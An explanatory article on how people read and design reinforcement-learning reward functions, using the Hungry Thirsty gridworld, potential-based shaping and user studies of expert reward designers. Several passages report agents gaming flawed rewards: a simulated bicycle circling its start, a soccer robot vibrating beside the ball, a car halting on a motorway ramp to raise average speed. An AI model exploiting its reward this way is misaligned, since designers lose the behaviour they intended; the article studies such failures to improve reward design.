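# How people read reward functions and predict agent behaviour from them

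## What does a reward function say, and what does it leave unsaid?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to make a series of decisions. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a board game, a simulated road or a computer terminal, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training changes the agent's behaviour to increase the sum of its rewards. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. Engineers often write it by hand, and it is their main way of setting the agent's task, so anyone who writes, checks or approves a reward function needs to predict what an agent trained on it will do. This is hard because the function gives rewards for single steps, while training works on their sum.

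### From single rewards to a ranking of behaviour

At each moment the environment is in some state: in chess, the position of the pieces; for a delivery robot, perhaps its location and battery charge. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and the reward function assigns a number to that step. The number can depend on the state, the action, the state that follows, or all of these. The sequence of states and actions in one run is a trajectory, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards usually counting for less:

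G(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here τ (tau) is the trajectory, r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ is the reward for the second, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value at γ = 0.99 and almost nothing at γ = 0.9. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. For example, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 100 at γ = 0.99. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that practitioners often discount in tasks that end, too.

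A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Because the environment and the agent's choices may both be random, one policy can lead to many trajectories. The goal of training is therefore to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the trajectories that could result. A policy that reaches this maximum is optimal.

The real content of a reward function is how its returns rank trajectories. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) gives a driving example. Suppose a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and a crash has −50. A driver who arrives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, which beats staying parked, though most people would leave the car where it is. The three returns imply that a one-in-ten chance of a crash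 is acceptable, even though nobody wrote that down.

In practice, designers have a ranking of whole drives in mind but write rewards for individual steps. Knox (2024), in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, gives an example with +1 for each step of progress, −1 for a crash and 0 for standing still. A car that makes four steps of progress and then crashes collects +3, while a parked car collects 0. Each number looks reasonable by itself, but the drive that ends in a crash scores higher than staying parked. The training algorithm has no access to the designer's ranking, so it pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour has the highest total reward.

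The discount factor, γ, is part of the specification too. A reward of 2 received ten steps from now is worth 1.81 at γ = 0.99 and 0.70 at γ = 0.9, so it ranks above an immediate reward of 1 in the first case and below it in the second. The reward function is the same in both cases, so a person who sees only the reward function can't tell which option ranks higher.

Reward functions with quite different numbers can also rank behaviour the same way. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, and neither does adding a constant to every reward, provided that all trajectories have the same length. Knox points out that adding a constant can change the ranking in ordinary tasks where reaching a goal or failing ends the run. In those tasks, an extra +1 per step rewards the agent for delaying the end. Whether a reward of 5 is large, or even good, depends on what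 else the agent could have collected and for how long.

### A small world for testing: Hungry Thirsty

Much of the evidence on how practitioners handle reward functions comes from one toy environment. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) introduced it in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* as a 6 × 6 grid in which an agent has a single lifetime of 75,000 steps. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) split that lifetime into short episodes and gave the task to human experts. This section uses the 2023 rules.

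The agent moves on a grid of 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 cells, with walls blocking some passages. Food is in one corner and water in another. Their locations vary between agents but stay fixed while an agent trains. On each step the agent moves one cell, eats, or drinks. Eating works only at the food, and only if the agent is not thirsty. The agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten. Drinking at the water ends thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 on each step, so after about ten steps on average. An episode lasts 200 steps. The task metric, the measure of success the designer cares about, is the number of steps without hunger.

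Good behaviour is easy to describe. The agent goes to the water and drinks when it is thirsty, and otherwise goes to the food and eats until it is thirsty again. Trips between food and water take time, so no agent gets near 200 steps without hunger. Muslimani and colleagues calculate that the best policy averages about 96 in a 4 × 4 layout with food and water in neighbouring corners.

A reward function for this world is a list of four numbers, [a, b, c, d], one for each combination of hunger and thirst, so the reward does not depend directly on the agent's location. The table shows three such functions.

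| On this step the agent is | Symbol | Task metric as reward | Reward for not being thirsty | Best function in the 2009 search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hungry and thirsty | a | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| hungry only | b | 0 | 1 | −0.01 |
| thirsty only | c | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| neither | d | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Four numbers and a paragraph of rules ought to be within anyone's reach, though experts often fail at exactly this task.

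### What earns reward, what is optimal, what an agent will do

"What does this reward function mean?" can be a request for any of three answers, which call for different knowledge.

A reader may only need to say what earns reward. The four numbers in [0, 1, 0, 1] are enough to show that the agent earns reward on any step when it isn't thirsty.

Naming the optimal behaviour is harder, because the reader has to combine the numbers with the rules of the world and add up rewards over time. Under [0, 1, 0, 1], the optimal policy is to walk to the water and keep drinking. An agent that follows it collects nearly all the available reward but rarely eats, so it fails at the task. Booth and colleagues removed such functions from their computer experiments because the optimal policies were so plainly wrong.

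The last column of the table is harder to interpret. It gives a reward of 1.0 when the agent is fed and thirsty and 0.5 when it is fed and not thirsty. This difference gives the agent no reason to be thirsty, although it looks like a bonus for thirst. An agent cannot eat while thirsty, so it can be fed and thirsty only if thirst returns on the same step on which it eats. That happens one time in ten whatever the agent does, so a meal yields 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.55 on average under any policy. A designer could replace both numbers with 0.55 without changing the optimal policy. A reader can't work this out from the four reward values without also knowing the rule about eating.

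Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) formalize this kind of reading in *Goals vs. Rewards*. In their prediction problem, a person gets a task, an objective and one trajectory, and must decide whether an optimal agent could produce that trajectory. In their specification problem, the person gets a trajectory and must find an objective that makes it optimal. They call an objective underspecified when optimal agents could also produce trajectories other than the target. For example, if every reward is zero, all policies tie, so any possible trajectory is optimal, including the one the designer wanted.

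Both problems assume an agent that has found an optimal policy. Real agents have limited training and may end up with a worse one, so predicting what a particular learning algorithm will produce is a separate task. Booth and colleagues trained agents on [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] with two standard algorithms, DDQN and A2C, for 5,000 episodes each. Over all of training, the DDQN agents averaged 232,055 steps without hunger and the A2C agents averaged 107, so the A2C agents practically never learned to eat. These averages came from ten runs and were picked out because the contrast was so large. In a repeat with 30 runs, the gap was smaller but still there. The estimated range was 94,790 to 182,944 steps for DDQN and reached no higher than 59,114 for A2C.

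Even a faultless reward function doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will do the task well. Muslimani and colleagues trained agents on [0, 0, 10, 10], which is the task metric times ten, using three algorithms and a range of settings. After training, the agents averaged about 50 steps without hunger per episode, and the results varied widely. That average is roughly half of the 96 steps possible in the easy layout, although harder layouts may explain part of the gap.

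These distinctions affect how much researchers can conclude from an experiment on human readers. If they ask participants which trajectory is optimal, the correct answer follows from the rules. If they score a participant's choice of reward function by the performance of trained agents, as Muslimani and colleagues do, the score also depends on the algorithms. A participant could then reason correctly about the optimum and still be marked wrong.

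### Sparse and dense rewards

In Hungry Thirsty, agents can learn with the task metric as their reward function. Designers in other settings often can't use the task metric this way, which is a large part of why the reward functions people have to read are complicated.

A sparse reward function gives the same base reward, usually zero, on almost every step and a higher one on very few. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, measure sparsity by reward density, the share of possible transitions between states that earn more than the base reward, but they set no threshold below which a function counts as sparse. The typical sparse function gives 1 for success and 0 otherwise. *RDA* (2026), a paper on automated reward design for robots, uses this as its baseline. A dense reward function gives informative feedback on most steps. In the robot benchmarks that *RDA* uses, the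 hand-written dense functions add up terms such as closeness to the goal, penalties for losing balance and a bonus for success.

Sparse reward functions are much easier for people to read than dense ones, but they can be harder for agents to learn from. If a chess program gets 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, its expected return without discounting is its probability of winning. But an agent improves by comparing better runs with worse ones, and if no run succeeds, every return is zero and the agent can't tell which runs were better. *T1* (2026), which trained a language-model agent for long tasks in a computer terminal, had this problem because many tasks were too hard for the model to finish, so partly correct attempts earned the same zero as useless ones. *T1* switched to giving partial credit for each automated check that an attempt passed.

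How much a sparse reward hinders learning depends on how often the agent succeeds at the start. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model that already solved 66.1% of mazes rose to 72.9% after 1,000 training steps on a success-only reward. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, the model went from 2.4% to 2.5% with the same kind of reward. Sometimes a sparse reward only slows training. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. It trained more slowly with a flat −1 per step and +100 at the end than with detailed feedback, but performed equally well by the end of training.

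More frequent reward does not by itself make a task easier. Molinghen and Lenaerts built a small maze with 101 transitions, three of which led to the rewarded exit, and then blocked up to four of the unrewarded ones. This raised the share of transitions that were rewarded, but a randomly moving agent found the exit less often. In another experiment, agents had to cross laser beams to reach an exit, and the researchers added a reward for each first crossing, delayed by zero to four steps. The amount of reward stayed the same, but the agents learned better policies the sooner it came.

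Designers try to place extra rewards at useful intermediate steps, a practice known as reward shaping. In the best function found by Singh and colleagues, the penalty is 0.04 larger when a hungry agent is also thirsty, and that small difference is enough to make water attractive. Among the 3,240 functions they tried, performance peaked at this value and was quite sensitive to changes in it. Some functions rewarded the absence of thirst so heavily that agents drank enough but ate too seldom. Zhang (2025) warns in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* that badly made dense rewards can produce unintended behaviour. Every term a designer adds to speed up learning also counts towards the total reward, so it can change which behaviour earns the most, and it gives the reader one more quantity to trace.

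### Two measures used in the experiments

Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings of the same items agree, from −1 (exactly reversed order) to 1 (identical order), with values near 0 meaning no relation. NASA-TLX is a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task felt. People rate the task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration.

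## Why is it hard to predict behaviour from a reward function?

A practitioner in a user study by Muslimani and colleagues complained that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function" and guess what will happen. The optimal policy is hard to work out, and training adds to the difficulty.

### Rewards add up

In the 4 × 4 Hungry Thirsty grid, the reward function [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] lists the rewards for a step on which the agent is hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither, respectively. Whether the optimal agent ever eats depends on how far the food is from the water, even though the worst condition has the lowest reward and the best has the highest.

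Compare two ways of behaving. One agent stays at the water and keeps drinking. It is always hungry, and thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each step, so it is free of thirst nine steps in ten. Its average reward per step is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.05) = 0.445

The other agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty and walks back. If thirst strikes on the way to the food, it turns round at once. Suppose the food is d steps away. The agent always takes the first step of the walk. It takes the second only if it isn't thirsty yet, which has probability 0.9, the third with probability 0.9², and so on. The average length of the outward walk is therefore

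m = 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ᵈ⁻¹ = (1 − 0.9ᵈ) / 0.1

The walk back is equally long. Thirst takes ten steps to return on average, which leaves 10 − m steps for eating.

| Part of the round trip | Reward per step | Average steps, food 3 away | Average steps, food 9 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food, hungry only | 0.5 | 2.71 | 6.13 |
| Eating | 1.0 | 7.29 | 3.87 |
| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | −0.05 | 2.71 | 6.13 |
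| Total reward ÷ total steps | | 8.51 ÷ 12.71 = 0.67 | 6.63 ÷ 16.13 = 0.41 |

When the food is 3 steps away, walking earns 0.67 per step, which is much better than staying at the water. When it is 9 steps away, walking earns only 0.41 per step, so the agent does better to stay at the water and never eat. Staying becomes the better choice somewhere between 7 and 8 steps.

This simplified calculation ignores discounting and the end of the episode, allows no time for drinking, and counts thirst only from the step after it begins. Together, the last two simplifications slightly favour the walking agent, but not enough to change the result in either layout. Booth and colleagues, who got this reward function from an expert in their user study, found the same reversal using value iteration, which computes a near-optimal policy from the known rules of an environment. The optimal policy did the task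 properly when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but kept the agent hungry and free of thirst when they were as far apart as possible.

The four numbers contain no information about distance, so a reader can't find this fault without knowing the layouts. Testing the function may not reveal it either. A designer who happened to train agents only with food and water close together would see them eat and have no reason to suspect a problem.

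Behaviour depends on the size of the numbers in a reward function as well as their order. If the second number falls from 0.5 to 0.3, walking becomes the better choice in the far layout too, by about 0.34 to 0.27, although the four conditions keep the same order. When two actions are nearly tied, a much smaller change can switch which one is better. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that when two actions are equally good, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can make one of them the only optimal choice. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent will behave roughly as intended because its reward function is nearly correct.

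### Different numbers can mean the same thing

A reader can also make the opposite mistake of seeing a difference between reward functions that rank all behaviour identically. The equivalence is easy to recognize when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number. It is harder to recognize under potential-based shaping, a way of adding intermediate rewards described in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999).

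The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential (Φ is the Greek letter phi). States closer to the goal usually get a higher potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, its reward becomes

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Roughly speaking, the agent gains when it moves to a state with higher potential and pays when it moves back. Over a run of three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted extra rewards add up to

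[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. In a task that never ends, the term for the last state shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. In a task that ends, designers normally set the potential of every end state to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the starting state. Every trajectory from that state gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Muslimani and colleagues prove that this holds only for comparisons with the same starting conditions. If two sets of trajectories start differently, some choice of potentials can reverse their order.

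Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives a small example without discounting. A bicycle can move forward or back along a row of four positions, at a cost of 1 per step, and the final step from the fourth position to the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer might add 3 to the reward for every forward step before the last. Alternatively, the designer could give the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9 as well. (The goal's potential needn't be zero here, because a run can end nowhere else.)

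| Reward function | Step forward | Step back | Direct trip from the far end | Effect of one extra step back and forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | 97 | −2 |
| Bonus for each forward step | +2 | −1 | 106 | +1 |
| Potential-based shaping | +2 | −4 | 106 | −2 |

With the simple bonus, the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes back and forward again, so it does best by never reaching the goal. With potentials, it loses 2 on the same detour, as it did originally. The first and third rows rank all trips the same way, but someone comparing the rows by eye might well pair the second with the third, since both give +2 for progress.

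Agents have earned reward in ways their designers did not intend. Klassen quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal and did not penalize it for driving away. The bicycle drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) lists similar failures. In one, a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

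Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this kind of bonus on a 9 × 9 grid. The agent had to get through the one opening in a wall or a strip of lava, and it could see only the cells around it. It received a bonus for each move that brought it closer to the goal and no penalty for moves away. They calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells could give the agent a discounted total bonus of about 2.0, on the same scale as the reward for reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task.

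Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping and positive rescaling are the only changes that are safe in every environment. Any other change can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows something about the environment that rules this out. Designers often add terms without this form, and so do language models when they write reward functions. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the generated rewards in its experiments carry no such guarantee. A bonus on every step can reward delay, and even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which run scores higher. To judge an added term, a reader therefore has to work out whether it cancels over a whole run, which can't be determined from its size on a single step.

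### Terms interact

Designers often build a reward function from several terms, each of which makes sense by itself. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, studied how such terms combine. They trained agents to control the 26 muscles of a simulated human arm, using up to three terms:

reward = w₁ × bonus − w₂ × distance − w₃ × effort

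The bonus is for completing the task, the distance is between the fingertip and the target, and the effort term penalises muscle use. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each term counts. In one task, the arm has four seconds to press whichever of four coloured buttons matches a display.

Agents trained with a bonus for pressing the right button and a penalty for effort did not start to move, even though those two terms seem to describe the whole task. The same pair produced no movement in a second task, where the arm had to hold its fingertip inside a target in mid-air. This is probably because an untrained arm moves more or less at random, so it rarely earns the bonus but is penalised for every muscle contraction. Training therefore pushes the agent towards keeping still.

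The behaviour produced by the other combinations is no easier to guess from the terms alone. With only the bonus, the arm learned to press the green button most of the time but flailed at the other three. With only the distance term, it moved to the correct button but touched it from the side without pressing it properly. With both terms, it succeeded almost every time. An effort cost had stopped all movement in another reward function, but adding one to this pair barely reduced success under two of the four effort formulas that Selder and colleagues tried. Under the other two, success depended on the formula for distance.

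The task matters too. In a third task, where the fingertip had to follow a moving target for ten seconds, bonus plus effort worked well with three of the four effort formulas, while the fourth left the arm motionless. The agent could collect the bonus on every step its fingertip was inside the target, so the bonus also guided it during learning. A bonus weight of 8 worked well for the buttons with most effort formulas, but in the tracking task it gave worse results than no bonus. Selder and colleagues suspect that the repeated bonus added up to too much.

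Training one agent took between 12 and 72 hours, and the researchers generally ran the settings without a distance term only once, so the evidence for the failures to move comes from few runs. In the button task without an effort cost, the choice of terms mattered much more than the exact weights. Every bonus weight they tried from 0.5 to 100 gave complete success when combined with the distance term, though larger weights could slow learning.

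It isn't clear whether keeping still was the optimal policy for the bonus and effort terms combined or a poor policy in which training got stuck. A reader would need to know about the learning algorithm as well as the reward function to tell which it was.

### The result depends on the learner

Booth and colleagues measured how much the success of a reward function depends on the algorithm and its settings. They began with Q-learning, a basic algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each state and updates the estimates from the agent's experience. They trained agents on 5,196 Hungry Thirsty reward functions under three discount factors and two learning rates. The learning rate controls how far each new experience shifts an estimate. For every function and setting, they trained ten agents for 2,000 episodes and counted the steps without hunger throughout training. They ranked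 the functions by this count and compared the rankings.

A second experiment compared the algorithms Q-learning, DDQN, A2C and PPO. The last three use neural networks and take minutes to train each agent, so Booth and colleagues limited the experiment to 107 reward functions. Experts in their user study wrote these functions, and each had a correct optimal policy when food and water were in neighbouring corners.

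| Reward functions | Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | The other four pairs of algorithms | −0.08 to −0.01 |

These figures are very low. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that in about 54% of pairs of reward functions, the one that does better at a discount factor of 0.99 also does better at 0.8, compared with 50% by chance.

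Changing the discount factor can change the optimal policy, so some disagreement between those rankings is expected even from perfect learners. The learning rate doesn't affect the optimal policy, yet the correlation between the rankings for the two learning rates was only 0.11. A perfect reader would approve of all 107 expert functions in the easy layouts, including [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], on which DDQN agents did well but A2C agents almost never learned to eat.

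Random variation between training runs probably accounts for part of the disagreement, because it pulls correlations towards zero and each average came from only ten runs. But the largest differences remained when Booth and colleagues ran more trials. They ran 1,000 more with [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], a function that gives a positive reward only when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty. The estimated average was 4,965 to 20,234 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.99, and 86,653 to 101,922 at 0.8. These results all come from one small grid world.

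Reward functions that rank all behaviour identically can still lead to different training results. The best of the 5,196 functions at a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05. Every episode lasts 200 steps, so this change doesn't affect how the function ranks behaviour. The task metric was also among the 5,196 but performed worse, though chance may have contributed.

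Some algorithms are sensitive to the scale of the rewards by design. SAC, an algorithm common in robotics, adds a bonus for varied actions to the reward. Doubling all the rewards halves the bonus relative to them, so the agent explores less. For this reason, *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues, 2024) treats the reward scale as one more setting to tune. Dierkes and colleagues also trained PPO agents to land a simulated spacecraft, pairing 100 values of a learning setting with 100 values of a reward weight. The settings and the weights depended on each other, more strongly in some pairs than in others, so the best weight may differ from one learning setting to another.

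Potential-based shaping can also make behaviour hard to predict, even though it doesn't change the optimal policy. In the lava task, Khabibullaev and Dandekar used potentials that rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Stepping into lava ends the run, so lava had to have a potential of 0 as well. When the potential followed straight-line distance, an agent halfway to the goal gained about 0.5 from stepping into the lava and at most about 0.12 from a step towards the goal. The extra rewards over a whole run are the same whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never optimal. But PPO learns from the rewards of individual steps, and this potential more than doubled the number of deaths early in training without detectably speeding up learning. A potential based on the shortest open path did speed up learning, but in the version of the task with an ordinary wall, some agents with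 a narrow field of view got stuck in loops and never learned the task.

A more powerful learner can also behave quite differently from a weaker one with the same reward function. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained neural networks of different sizes to control a car joining a simulated motorway. The designer wanted a short average journey time, but the reward was for a high average speed. Small networks let the car merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp so that the many cars on the motorway didn't have to brake. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car made no progress. Behaviour changed abruptly in this way as the networks grew in four of the nine flawed reward functions that Pan and colleagues tested.

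Knowing the optimal policy is not always enough to predict what an agent will do. Someone who could always work it out would probably have foreseen the stopped car, but would have been wrong about the smaller networks, which earned less reward and served the designer better, and about the A2C agents that stayed hungry even though their reward function had a correct optimal policy.

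## How do reinforcement learning practitioners write and read reward functions?

Practitioners mostly find out what a reward function does by training an agent on it. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 people at two US research universities and two large companies, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two of them (92%) had used trial and error to refine their latest reward function. Fifteen said they relied on intuition about how the agent would learn when writing the first draft, and 15 said they started from someone else's function (respondents could choose several answers).

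To judge a draft reward function, 18 practitioners watched the agent after training and 15 plotted some measure of performance. Only two scored example trajectories, the one check on the list that doesn't involve training an agent. When progress stalled, 13 changed the reward function to help the agent learn and 11 changed the algorithm or its settings. So many of them used the reward function to speed up training as well as to specify the task.

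The survey is small, but Booth and colleagues also cite a review of autonomous driving research, and every publication in that review reported trial and error. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) still describes the practice as common among experts, though it relies on the same two sources.

### Thirty people, one hour each

Booth and colleagues then observed 30 people from four US research universities as they worked on Hungry Thirsty. The participants were 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. To count as an expert, a person had to have done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth.

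Each participant read the rules, then chose the four reward numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, including the discount factor. They trained an agent, looked at the results and tried again, thinking aloud throughout. The software plotted the number of steps without hunger, the return under the participant's own reward function, and a map of where the agent spent its time. Participants could also watch a trained agent for one episode. They had to train at least three agents, and after 55 minutes they submitted their best combination of rewards, algorithm and settings. Everyone received $40, and the designers of the ten best-performing agents were promised another $10.

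The food and water moved each time a participant trained a new agent, so a second reward function could seem better than the first only because the food was now closer. Four of the 12 possible placements put food and water in opposite corners, and a participant who trained three agents had about a 30% chance of seeing none of those four.

### Valid nearby, invalid far away

Booth and colleagues tested whether each submitted function described the task correctly, regardless of what a particular algorithm might learn from it. They used value iteration to compute a near-optimal policy for the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], with a discount factor of 0.99, and another for the participant's function with the participant's own discount factor. Then they ran both policies for 100 episodes and compared the average number of steps without hunger. If the two averages were the same, they counted the participant's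 function as valid for that placement of food and water.

| Grid | Participants | Steps from food to water, nearest and farthest | Valid in the near layout | Valid in the far layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 12 | 5 and 16 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 | 18 | 3 and 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

At least 11 people therefore wrote a function whose optimal policy does the task when food and water are close together and fails when they are far apart. The 47% is a rough figure because there were only 30 participants, and a standard 95% interval is about 30% to 64%. Booth and colleagues switched to the smaller grid after watching the first 12 participants struggle, so participants weren't randomly assigned to the two rows.

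The test is also strict, since a function that makes the agent miss a few meals seems to fail just as one that keeps the agent at the water does. The test includes the participant's discount factor, so some failures may come from a low discount factor, which makes distant food less attractive, rather than from the four numbers.

Still, every participant could have given a valid answer by entering the goal directly as [0, 0, 1, 1], since the instructions stated the goal and the software plotted it. All the available algorithms could learn from that function, and under PPO and A2C it did better than any other in the set of 107 functions used to compare algorithms. Yet 97% of participants shaped their rewards. The form may have encouraged this, since people given four boxes for four conditions will tend to put a different number in each. But the habit isn't limited to this form. In *The Trajectory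 Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 10 of 11 participants also chose dense rewards over sparse ones when they tuned a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft, though dense feedback may have been more useful in that task.

### Ranking conditions instead of adding up rewards

In the recordings, most participants (83%) judged how good each of the four conditions was and turned that ranking into numbers, which may be how the invalid functions arose. Participant P25, for example, gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, as the best condition, and −1 to being both, as the worst. P25 also considered thirst worse than hunger, and so gave 0.3 to being only hungry and −0.35 to being only thirsty.

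Booth and colleagues call this reading myopic because the reader judges each state by itself and ignores how rewards add up over time. They report that the optimal policy for P25's function is to stay at the water and drink forever.

The rough calculation that revealed the fault in [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] also shows what went wrong here. The table gives the average reward per step for an agent that stays at the water and for one that goes back and forth to eat. The second and third functions are variations on P25's.

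| Reward function | Stay at the water | Eat, food 3 steps away | Eat, food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| P25's: [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] | 0.17 | 0.42 | −0.03 |
| No reward for hungry only: [−1.0, 0, −0.35, 1.0] | −0.10 | 0.36 | −0.14 |
| Smaller penalty as well: [−0.05, 0, −0.35, 1.0] | −0.005 | 0.56 | 0.22 |

When the food is nine steps away, P25's agent gets more reward by staying at the water. When the food is three steps away, it gets more by eating, at least if later rewards count for nearly as much as early ones. The −1, which the agent receives on every step of the walk back from the food, is a larger problem than the 0.3, which it receives on most steps at the water. The −1 was meant to penalise being hungry and thirsty at once, but in practice it penalises travelling to the food. Removing the 0.3 doesn't make eating the better choice when the food is nine steps away. The −0.35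 hardly matters, because the agent is rarely fed and thirsty at once.

Participant P5 noticed this problem and decided the penalty was too large because "the agent knows it will be penalized on the way back". Such remarks were less common, with only 30% of participants mentioning rewards accumulating or how often the agent would visit a state.

Noticing the principle did not always prevent mistakes. Participant P23 warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, especially together with a penalty for being both, because the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". P23 then submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which has both features and produces this behaviour in the far layout. Detecting the problem requires a calculation that few people could do in their heads during a one-hour session.

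Booth and colleagues conclude that people wrote invalid functions mainly because they overlooked how rewards accumulate. This conclusion comes from a qualitative analysis, in which they summarized every statement in the transcripts and grouped the 990 summaries into 212 narrow themes and then 10 broad ones. The paper doesn't compare how often people who ranked states and people who thought about sums produced valid functions. But 25 participants ranked states and 14 submitted functions that were valid in the far layout, so at least nine must have done both, which suggests that ranking states is risky but doesn't always fail.

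### People who give rewards by hand

People without technical training show a similar pattern when they reward an agent directly. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) recruited trainers online to teach a simulated robot to find water in a 30-cell maze. The trainers pressed one key to reward the robot and another to punish it. The robot built a model of each trainer's rewards and planned with it, using one of five discount factors from 0 (only the next reward counts) to 1.

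The agents did worse as the discount factor rose. The difference in success between discount factors of 0 and 1 was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0006, with seven to ten trainers in each group). This happened because people gave so much positive reward. Of the trainers, 86.6% created at least one loop of moves with a positive total, so a far-sighted agent could collect more reward by repeating the loop than by reaching the water, which ended the run.

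Booth and colleagues cite this as evidence that non-experts are myopic too. But Knox and Stone also tested a version in which reaching the water sent the agent back to the start and rewards kept counting, and performance was generally high at every discount factor below 1. The safest conclusion is that an agent shouldn't just add up people's feedback in a task that ends at the goal. The trainers' rewards could still guide an agent that planned ahead, as long as it could keep earning rewards after reaching the goal.

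*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation, which is that people use reward to signal that an action is right. For example, an owner might give a dog a biscuit for each step along the path to the house. The dog will learn the path if it takes the biscuit to mean "correct", but if it wants as many biscuits as possible, it will walk back and forth and never go in. In three sets of experiments, people who trained virtual dogs and learning algorithms showed a strong bias towards using reward to mean "correct", and they created loops that a reward-maximizing learner could exploit.

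P25's four numbers make good sense as a message of this sort, since they mark conditions as good or bad. It is less certain that experts make the mistake for the same reason. They wrote a rule in advance and had studied how agents use reward, whereas the people in the teaching experiments reacted to behaviour as they saw it.

### Giving up a better function for a worse one

Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and all but two tried more than one. About half named a specific fault before making at least one of their changes. Others relied on intuition or hearsay. P25 had heard that the scale of the rewards mattered, and P28 gave one condition "some arbitrary small value".

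These revisions often made the reward function worse. Booth and colleagues trained agents on every function the participants had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. Of the 22 people who had tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in the near layout, 15 (68%) had discarded a function that did clearly better than their final choice under at least one of the three algorithms. P20, for example, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes of DDQN training, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave 1,031.

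Booth and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that participants fitted their reward functions to the algorithms and settings they were using. Booth (2024), in *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study, likewise concludes that experts write rewards with respect to the algorithm. That may be right, but the test doesn't establish it, because it replaces each participant's algorithm and settings with standard ones and so can't show whether the final function suited the participant's own choices better. A participant misled by one lucky training run, or by a layout with the food nearby, would produce the same result.

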